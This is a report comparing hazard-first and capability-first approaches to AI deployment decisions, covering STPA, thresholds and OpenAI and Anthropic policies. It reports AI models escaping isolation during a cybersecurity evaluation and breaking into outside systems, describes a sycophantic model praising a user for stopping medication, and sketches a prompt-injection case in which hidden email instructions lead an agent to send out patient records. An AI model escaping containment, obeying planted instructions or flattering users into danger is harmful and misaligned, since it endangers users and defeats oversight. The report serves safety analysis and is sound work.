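# Listing hazards first or classifying capabilities first: two ways to decide whether to deploy an AI system

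## The two orders and the terms they use

A deployment decision determines who, if anyone, may use an AI system and with what safeguards. A developer makes one before it opens a model to customers or to its own staff, and a regulator makes one where the law requires prior approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models.

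People deciding whether to deploy an AI system can start by listing the harms it might cause, work out how each would come about, and derive the safeguards and the decision from that list. Or they can place the system in a class, by its abilities, size or legal category, and apply the safeguards for that class. Engineers of aircraft and medical devices have long worked from hazards. AI developers mostly publish policies that classify. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a named domain, such as cyberattack, at which the company must add safeguards.

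### Losses, hazards and threat models

Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. To illustrate the terms, suppose a hospital wants to install an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to sort staff email, look up patient records and book appointments.

A loss is an outcome that the people affected or responsible find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes deaths, property damage and leaks of sensitive information among its examples. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback between the parts of a system, including people. For the hospital, one loss would be strangers reading patients' records.

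A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. In the hospital's case, a hazard might be that the agent sends patient records to an address outside the hospital. No loss follows if nobody ever opens the mailbox, but the hospital cannot count on that. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas also exclude states that the system needs for its ordinary work. An aircraft in flight can crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly. Likewise, "the agent can read patient records" is not a hazard, because the hospital needs the agent to read them.

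Not every engineer uses the word "hazard" this way. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that traditional methods define a hazard as a potential source of harm, typically one that arises when a component fails. The wider definition also covers cases in which nothing fails. For example, Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them off. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that software likewise leads to losses when it does what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it.

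A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm with the system, and by what steps. For example, a thief sends the hospital an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent reads it while sorting the mail, follows the instructions, gathers records and sends them out. A safeguard makes that harm less likely or less severe. The hospital could require staff to approve every message sent outside the hospital.

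Some risk remains after any safeguard. For example, a tired clerk may approve a message without reading it. The remaining risk is called residual risk, and the decision-maker finally accepts or refuses it. Risk here means the probability and severity of harm to people, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from an international safety standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, commits the company to withhold a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI also commits to record why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

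### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ties propensity to real deployment conditions, including the prompts and safety mechanisms the system will encounter. If the hospital's agent can find a flaw in the records software and get past its access controls, that is a capability. Whether the agent looks for a flaw or reports the problem to the staff when those controls block a booking depends on its propensity.

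A model's abilities and tendencies don't always match. A strong model may be able to write an effective attack program but reliably decline to do so, while a weak one may keep trying to get round restrictions and failing. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which the company mostly describes as exploratory, rest largely on ability, such as the ability to evade monitoring reliably. A model that could evade its monitors would meet that part of the description even if it never tried to.

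Capabilities and propensities also require different evidence. One success in a test shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows little, because better tools or prompting might have let the model succeed. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound. To learn about a propensity, testers need to know how often a behaviour occurs in conditions like those of real use, which they may be unable to recreate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model it had trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its evaluations before deployment had not caught. OpenAI says the model's persistence helped it solve hard problems and also gave it more occasions to take unwanted actions.

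### Training, internal use and release

That model had not reached the public, so the word "deployment" needs care. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguished three settings: research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, describes the safeguards the company relies on in each setting and the safety review between one setting and the next.

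During research, which covers training and testing, OpenAI cuts models off from the internet and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It does not yet trust alignment (the model behaving as its developers intend) to prevent harm alone. Once staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Isolation offers less protection there, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests or actions. Public release brings many more users and tasks, along with people who want to cause harm. OpenAI then adds investigations after the fact and, for its most capable models, outside testing.

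Approving a system for one setting therefore doesn't decide whether to approve it for others. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a check applied only at release would not have covered it.

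Written policies differ, even within one company, on which stages of development and deployment they cover. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to deploy it. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It extends to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats continuing a training run as a separate decision. The company wants structured safety documentation before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured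 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

### The two procedures

In outline, the hazard-first order runs as follows:

1. Name the losses that the people affected or responsible will not accept.
2. Describe the hazards that could lead to those losses in the setting at hand.
3. Trace how each hazard could arise.
4. Choose safeguards that prevent the hazards or limit the damage.
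5. Judge the residual risk and decide.

The capability-first order has a different beginning:

1. Measure the system against a trigger, such as an evaluation result or the amount of computing power that went into its training.
2. Place it in a capability level or a legal tier.
3. Apply the safeguards that go with that class.
4. Check that the safeguards are adequate, judge the residual risk and decide.

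A team that works hazard-first starts by asking what could go wrong in the setting where the system will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot that has the same abilities in a care home and a factory but poses different hazards. In the care home it moves among frail people who may do something unexpected, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory it mainly endangers the workers who service it, so the chief safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin.

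A capability-first team begins by asking what class of system it has. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage. This classification triggered stronger safeguards without OpenAI first having to say whose systems an attacker might choose.

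McDermid and colleagues, who write from the hazard-first tradition, object that a capability level is not a hazard. One of the levels Google DeepMind set for its models concerns the ability to acquire resources and run additional copies of itself. They point out that a model could use that ability to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer, and on the traditional view nobody can assess the benefit or the risk outside a particular application. This objection is persuasive for a robot or a hospital agent, but less so for a model that anyone can use for nearly anything. The setting for such a model includes every likely attacker, and knowing the model's abilities provides much of the information about the risk. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on capabilities is unsurprising, given how general the technology is.

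### Two meanings of "top-down"

In the debate over AI deployment, listing hazards first is the "bottom-up" approach because it builds a decision out of particular harms. Classifying capabilities first is "top-down" because it assigns a class and then derives the duties from it. Safety engineers use the same terms differently. McDermid and colleagues explain that an engineer who draws a fault tree works top-down, starting from a known hazard and deducing its causes. Bottom-up work, usually done through failure modes and effects analysis, starts with the ways single components can fail, such as a sticking valve, and traces the effects up to the whole system.

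STPA starts from losses, and Leveson and Thomas describe its underlying accident model as working "top-down rather than bottom up". An engineer who hears someone recommend a "bottom-up" approach to AI may therefore well think of starting from component failures, which STPA avoids. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses the terms in another way, with analysts deriving hazards downward from a general taxonomy and adding known failure modes from below to build a single list. To avoid confusion, this report calls the two orders "hazard-first" and "capability-first".

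### What the orders share

The two orders are not fully separate, because setting capability thresholds starts with listing harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses threat modelling for misuse to identify suitable thresholds. It defines a threshold as a level at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also moves from threat models to critical capabilities to thresholds, and advises evaluators to agree on the threshold while designing the test, before they have results. Even OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework specifies a loss near its start. The severe harms in its scope include a single incident to which a model materially contributes and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

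Some proposals tie thresholds even more directly to harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. They find risk thresholds more principled. However, the numbers these thresholds require are hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives its misuse limits from expected harm, but for biological risk it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a mixed approach in which a company first names intolerable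 outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them, then tests whether a model could be misused in those ways.

Listing hazards first also requires some belief about what the system can do. If the hospital's analysts assume that the agent cannot write working code, they will not consider that it might build its own route past the mail filter. Mylius proposes explicitly using evaluation results in the hazard analysis, and using that analysis to identify where a company needs a threshold.

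The two orders differ in when hazards are listed and for which system. In a hazard-first decision, analysts list the hazards of the system they are assessing, in its own setting. In a capability-first decision, other people have already listed hazards for models in general and condensed the list into a few levels of ability. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes those levels as a proxy for risk. The quality of the proxy depends on the original list, and Mylius found mentions of workshops and expert discussions in developers' frameworks but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

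At the hospital, a team that asks only for the agent's capability level may learn that it falls below every threshold and never find out about the email with hidden instructions. A team that relies on its hazard list may catch the email but miss a new ability in the model's next version. Each team could in principle find what the other found, so the comparison here is about which risks teams miss in practice because of what they ask first.

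## How a hazard analysis leads to a deployment decision

Most of the work in a hazard-first decision is tracing how each hazard could occur. Engineers had methods for this decades before chat assistants existed. Those methods mainly identify component failures, so Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find the causes they miss.

### Three older methods

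Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. An engineer lists the functions of each component, or the steps of a process, and writes down how each could go wrong, what would follow, what might cause it and how anyone would notice. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) explains that the engineer then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the ratings into a Risk Priority Number. The team works on the highest numbers first. This can put a nuisance ahead of a deadly failure. A deadly failure that is rare and easy to spot might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that is common and hard to spot scores 2 × 7 × 7 = 98.

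Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant's design section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. "No flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, leads the team to discuss what could stop the flow, what would happen next and whether the operators would find out. As Leveson and Thomas point out, HAZOP starts from a deviation rather than a failure, so the team can identify cases where an operator closes a working valve at the wrong moment. But because the team measures deviations against the design, it may miss flaws in the design itself.

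Because a fault tree shows which combinations of causes lead to an unwanted event, an engineer can use it to calculate how likely the event is. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if two pumps fail together, and each pump fails once in 1,000 starts. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses cooling once in a million starts. But if both pumps share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 starts, the reactor loses cooling about once in 10,000 starts. An engineer who forgets the shared supply therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and the malfunction also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke.

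### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers using any of these methods divide a system into pieces or events, study each separately and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Older electromechanical machines met these conditions closely enough, but systems with a lot of software often don't.

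One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. But the software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA of the sensors might well have listed the false signal, but to see why it mattered, someone also had to know when the software would be running.

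Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands based on its process model, which is its set of beliefs about the state of the process. On this view, a wrong belief or missing feedback can cause an accident, as can a broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't show the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals would have left the cause in place, so the better repair was to add the missing feedback.

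### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with 20 million users. The assistant remembers facts about each user between conversations, and it can read web pages and fill in forms on them. The company has trained an updated model and wants to replace the current one with it.

The analysts start with what people value and turn each value into a loss. Users care about their health, their privacy and their money, which gives three losses:

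- L1: A user, or someone near the user, dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: A user's private information reaches someone the user did not want to have it.
- L3: A user loses a large sum of money.

They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, and invert each one into a constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The assistant encourages a user to act on a dangerous plan or a false belief. | L1, L3 | The assistant must not encourage dangerous plans or false beliefs. |
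| H2: The assistant passes private details to an outside site or person without the user's consent. | L2, L3 | Private details must stay inside the service unless the user consents to that disclosure. |
| H3: The assistant presents false information from the web as reliable advice on health or money. | L1, L3 | The assistant must not present such information as reliable unless it has good grounds. |
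| H4: The assistant carries on as usual with a user who is in immediate danger. | L1 | The assistant must direct a user in immediate danger to emergency help. |

In STPA, "the model flatters users" is a possible cause of H1 rather than a hazard. An analyst who listed it as the hazard would go straight to the model's training and might never look at the memory or at how the company decides on releases. For a similar reason, the constraints don't name solutions. The constraint for H2 leaves open whether the company adds a filter, asks users for permission or removes the assistant's ability to fill in forms.

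Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for when prevention fails. If private details get out, the company must detect the leak and close the route.

### Step two: the control structure

Next the analysts draw who controls what. They put each controller above the thing it controls, with commands going down and feedback coming up.

The release manager is at the top and can ship an update to the model, hold it back or return to the previous version. The monitoring team comes next. It sets the rules for the filters and can ask the manager to stop a release, but can't stop one itself. The filters block or pass users' messages, the model's replies and its requests to websites. They also add an emergency number when a conversation suggests that someone is in danger. The model answers users, writes notes to memory and sends requests to websites. Users give the model instructions, delete notes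 they don't want it to keep and decide whether to take its advice.

Feedback arrives by several routes. A user's thumbs-up rating appears on the release manager's dashboard the same day. Written complaints go to customer support, which sends the monitoring team a weekly summary. The filters log what they block. The monitoring team reports every two weeks to the release manager, who also sees the model's test results before a release.

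Even at this stage, the analysts can see that a complaint may take three weeks to reach the release manager, while praise arrives within a day. The filters also log only the messages they block, so nobody gets any feedback about the harmful ones they let through.

The analysts should draw the user both as controlling the chat assistant and as controlled by it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that in AI systems the same component could be the controller in one setting and the thing under control in another. For instance, if a hospital requires physicians to follow an alert, the alert effectively controls them. A user who asks the chat assistant for a recipe is in charge of it, but one who checks every decision with it may not be.

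An arrow in the drawing means only that someone can send a command. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that anyone obeys it.

### Step three: unsafe forms of "ship the updated model"

The analysts now take each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. A command that would do so in some context is an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions under four headings, which they regard as provably complete. At this company, the command "ship the updated model" begins a gradual rollout in which 1% of users get the update on day 1, 10% on day 4 and everyone on day 8.

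- Not given: The release manager does not ship the update while the current model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, a flaw that the update repairs (H2).
- Given: The release manager ships the update when it encourages dangerous plans more often than the current model does (H1).
- Wrong time or order: The release manager ships the update before the monitoring team has adjusted the filters to it, and the filters no longer recognise conversations with people in danger (H4).
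- Wrong duration: The release manager lets the rollout continue after users have begun to report leaks of private details (H2).

The first entry covers a delay, which is unsafe if the model already in use has a serious flaw. It is easy to overlook because people tend to think of a delay as the safe choice. The last entry exists only because the rollout takes a week. Leveson and Thomas leave the duration heading blank for a command that takes effect all at once.

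Each entry also describes the actual conditions, not what the manager believes. An entry such as "the release manager ships the update after wrongly concluding that it is safe" would mix the unsafe command with its cause, which belongs in the next step. As with hazards, the analysts can invert each entry to get a rule for the controller, such as "the release manager must not ship before the monitoring team has adjusted the filters".

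In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a similar command for a chat application that recommends hiking trails. Data scientists could change the version of the language model behind it. They might upgrade too early, trusting the new version without checking how it worked with the trail database, and disrupt the service. If they upgraded too late, users would be stuck with poor performance. This could happen if the data scientists had too much monitoring data to tell which problems were urgent.

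### Step four: two loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would fail to work.

In one case, the manager ships an update that encourages dangerous plans, thinking it is an improvement because 58% of users in a trial preferred its answers. People often like an assistant that agrees with them, so an overly agreeable model can do well in such a trial. Nobody has tested how the updated model responds to a dangerous plan. After the release, a user with bipolar disorder writes that he has stopped taking his medicine and feels wonderful. The assistant congratulates him and saves the decision to memory as something he is proud of. The filters miss this reply because they look for banned content, and it contains none. For three weeks the assistant keeps bringing up the decision with approval, and he keeps pressing the thumbs-up button,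 which raises the score on the manager's dashboard. Then he has a manic episode and crashes his car.

Much of this scenario is realistic, as OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update in 2025. No component breaks. The model gives answers that users like, the filters follow their rules and the dashboard shows the correct score. The flaw is in the manager's process model, because the manager treats approval as a sign of safety and gets no feedback that would correct this belief.

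In another scenario, the updated model starts copying details from memory into forms on outside websites. On day 2 a user complains that a clothes shop seems to know about her pregnancy. Customer support includes the complaint in its weekly summary, which reaches the monitoring team on day 7. The team confirms the problem and puts it in its next report to the release manager, on day 14. The manager tries to stop the rollout as soon as the report arrives, but all 20 million users have already had the update for six days. If the manager had known on day 3, the leak would have affected at most 200,000 people.

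Analysts also look at commands that a controller gives correctly but that don't have the intended effect. Suppose the manager switches back to the previous model after the car crash. The notes the updated model wrote are still in memory, so the old model reads that the user is proud of having stopped his medicine and may continue on that basis.

### From scenarios to go, delay or no

The analysts can turn what they have found into conditions for the release:

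1. In test conversations with users who describe dangerous plans, the updated model encourages the plan no more often than the current model does, and stays below a limit that the company sets in advance. Some of these conversations run over several simulated weeks with memory switched on. Approval ratings do not count towards passing.
2. Software outside the model blocks private details from going to other websites unless the user agrees to that disclosure.
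3. The monitoring team has adjusted the filters to the updated model and tested them before any user receives it.
4. Serious complaints reach the release manager within a day, and each stage of the rollout lasts at least three days.
5. A return to the previous model also removes the notes that the updated model wrote.

These conditions come from a single command, and none of them covers H3. A full analysis would also examine the other commands, including the filters' command to let a web page through.

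The release manager can approve the release if the company meets all the conditions and accepts the remaining risk. Suppose the updated model passes its tests, but customer support has no quick way to forward complaints. The release manager should delay the release, because the company can build the missing route in a few weeks without changing the model. Meanwhile, the current model still obeys hidden instructions, so the company should stop it from filling in forms until the update is ready. If instead the updated model encourages 6 dangerous plans in 100 and the current one encourages 2, the release manager should reject this version. The developers could retrain it. They could also propose releasing it without memory, but that would be a different system, so the analysts would have to recheck every hazard that the change affects.

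The company might also decide to change the control structure. At present the monitoring team has to persuade a manager who watches approval scores. If the team could stop a rollout directly, it would act sooner. Leveson and Thomas point out that when several people control the same process independently, each may assume another will act. The company would therefore need to specify who must stop the rollout and in which circumstances.

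Leveson and Thomas want hazard analysis to continue after release, for every planned change. They keep a written link from each constraint to its hazard and loss so that engineers can see what a change affects. A company that updates its model every few weeks may need those links for the method to be practical.

### Probabilities and acceptable risk

An STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a 2022 comparison of FMEA and STPA for machine learning, lists this as a difference between the two methods. Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out deliberately. They keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. They also doubt that anyone can assign meaningful failure rates to software and people, and they have seen real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there was a reasonable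 explanation of how they could happen.

That is a good reason not to strike hazards off the list early, but it is less help to a release manager choosing between repairs. A scenario that harms one in a million of the chat assistant's users each week harms 20 people a week, and the manager would want to know whether the figure is closer to 20 or 2,000. Stakeholders can rank the losses, and the hazards are then ranked by the losses they lead to. But H1, H3 and H4 can all lead to death or injury, so ranking doesn't separate them. The manager has to get the rates from tests and monitoring.

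STPA also has no rule for how much residual risk is acceptable. In the example, the company had to choose its own limit for condition 1, and it could not have used the four steps to determine whether 2 dangerous answers in 100 was low enough.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, an early model for writing code. The analysis defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Each hazard was then graded by severity and probability, and a rule assigned a decision to each pair of grades.

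| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| Major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
| Minor | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

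One of Khlaaf and colleagues' sample entries concerns a programmer whose code already has a bug. Codex tends to continue such code with more bugs, which could leave the finished program open to attack. They graded this hazard critical and probable, which means stop. With safeguards such as code-analysis tools and extra training, they lowered the probability to occasional, so senior managers could accept the risk. They admit that how far each safeguard lowers a grade is an open question, so the difference between stopping and possibly going ahead depended on an untested judgement. They recommended making the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the safety gained against the cost.

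They also measured what Codex could do before they analysed its hazards, and they concede that this order may seem counter-intuitive. They chose it because a traditional analyst already knows roughly what a system can and cannot do, whereas nobody knew that about a large language model. They then used the measurements to grade the hazards. They graded malicious use of Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems as catastrophic but improbable, because the model could handle only small, tightly specified tasks and struggled when a request involved four or more related variables. Later coding models far exceed that limit, so a grade based on it no longer holds.

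### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. They looked at how a company prepares the training data, how it combines the model with filters, and how an artist uses the result. Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. They found 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA, and many of these overlapped. With both methods, they noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups.

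The STPA also identified possible communication problems. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the filters, and the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images. These findings fit Leveson's argument, but they are weak evidence that STPA is the better method, because the same person led both analyses using the same interviews, and Rismani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

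Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then used STPA on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators. In the sepsis case, a clinician who misreads an alert or trusts it too much could make a wrong diagnosis. Someone auditing the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this risk. The researchers also found that retraining, updates and wider use could outpace the safeguards around a model. They consider this cause of losses specific to AI, since engineers have traditionally applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities. The same risk arises with every new version of a chat assistant.

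Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that an analyst's values affect what ends up on the list, and they suggest that several people analyse the same system and compare their results. Hong and colleagues tried to make the work cheaper by giving part of it to a language model. For the trail application, GPT-4o helped them find 145 losses to 20 groups of people and then 1,159 hazards, which cost less than $2 to generate. After merging duplicates, they had 50 hazards, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

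Some of the 50 hazards were useful to identify, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. But people still had to choose which ones to work on. For their demonstration, Hong and colleagues chose poor personalisation, missing monitoring and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. When they analysed their solution to the monitoring problem, a dashboard, they realised that nothing required anyone to look at it.

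A language model that helps with hazard analysis can create hazards itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards include unlogged model calls, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A release manager who relied on such a report could approve a model even though nobody had properly checked the analysis.

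Analysts have also begun to apply STPA to much larger losses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) covers outcomes up to human extinction.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, get closest to a safeguard that a company could put into a product. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails colleagues the reason. No attacker is involved. Using an adapted form of STPA, they derived two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone at a meeting about a change. They turned these into rules that software outside the agent can enforce, such as blocking any email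 that contains details private to someone other than the recipient.

They checked the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search for violations. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none within the limits of its search when the rules were added. This is much stronger assurance than trusting the agent to be discreet, though it depends on the calendar's privacy labels being correct. They had also not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent.

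Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with one narrow task. They argue that a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it hard to write precise safety requirements. The chat assistant has the same problem. Its four hazards cover only a small part of what 20 million people might ask it to do, and its analysts would have to keep adding to the list as they learned how people used it.

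## How capability thresholds lead to a deployment decision

A company that starts from capabilities asks whether the model can do any of a few things that would let someone, or the model itself, cause a catastrophe. It does not have to foresee everything 20 million people might ask of a chat assistant. If the model can do any of those few things, the company must have particular safeguards in place before it goes further. Writers on AI policy call such a rule an if-then commitment.

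### From a threat model to a decision

With biological weapons, for example, the threat model is a person with basic scientific training who wants to release a known pathogen but doesn't know how to produce it. A model could supply that knowledge, so the capability to monitor is giving expert help with laboratory work. The threshold sets how much help is too much, and OpenAI places it where a model gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

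Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, because that would mean watching novices build one. They use substitutes, such as questions about why a harmless laboratory procedure went wrong. Suppose experts think a model would substantially help a novice once it answered 80% of these questions correctly. The company might set its warning level at 60%, because the model may improve before the next test and the testers may not have found everything it can already do. If the model scores 50%, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it scores 65%, the company has to run a more realistic test or act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

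The threat model also shapes the safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example from May 2025. On weapons, Anthropic worried that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It reasoned that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. So it stopped requiring its security standard to hold against sophisticated insiders. This change follows from the threat model, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later.

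Finally, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. A company can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but crossing it changes what the company has to show before doing so.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. In the first, from September 2023, it graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL), an idea borrowed from biosafety levels, which require stricter containment in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

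That version also had a fixed safety margin. The tests were supposed to trigger an alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the capability threshold. Effective compute measures scale by counting better algorithms as extra computing power. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold margin ensures that no model can go from below the alarm level to past the threshold between two tests.

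The arithmetic is correct, but Anthropic could not tell what a model would be able to do after a sixfold increase. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the margin, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

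Version 2, from October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and instead required Anthropic to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It also stopped using ASLs to grade models and kept them as names for sets of safeguards, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes as technical and operational measures. This change let Anthropic match safeguards to a model's abilities. For example, a model that was dangerous in biology but weak at everything else could get strong protection against biological misuse without the precautions meant for a model that could act on its own.

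Anthropic's original policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. Version 2 also changed this threshold to a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test further and speed up its preparations. The company had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not call for the ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 2.1, published in March 2025, largely abandoned the system of levels. Anthropic acknowledged that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to one threshold and far from another, and the thresholds need different safeguards. The company therefore dropped its commitment to have tests for the next level defined by the time it built a model at the current one. It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

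Version 3, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What puts a system over it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. | Keep the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security measures. |
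| New chemical or biological weapons | It gives a well-funded team the expertise that only a few hundred leading specialists have. | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. | Publish its capabilities and propensities, the monitoring practices and the level of risk. |
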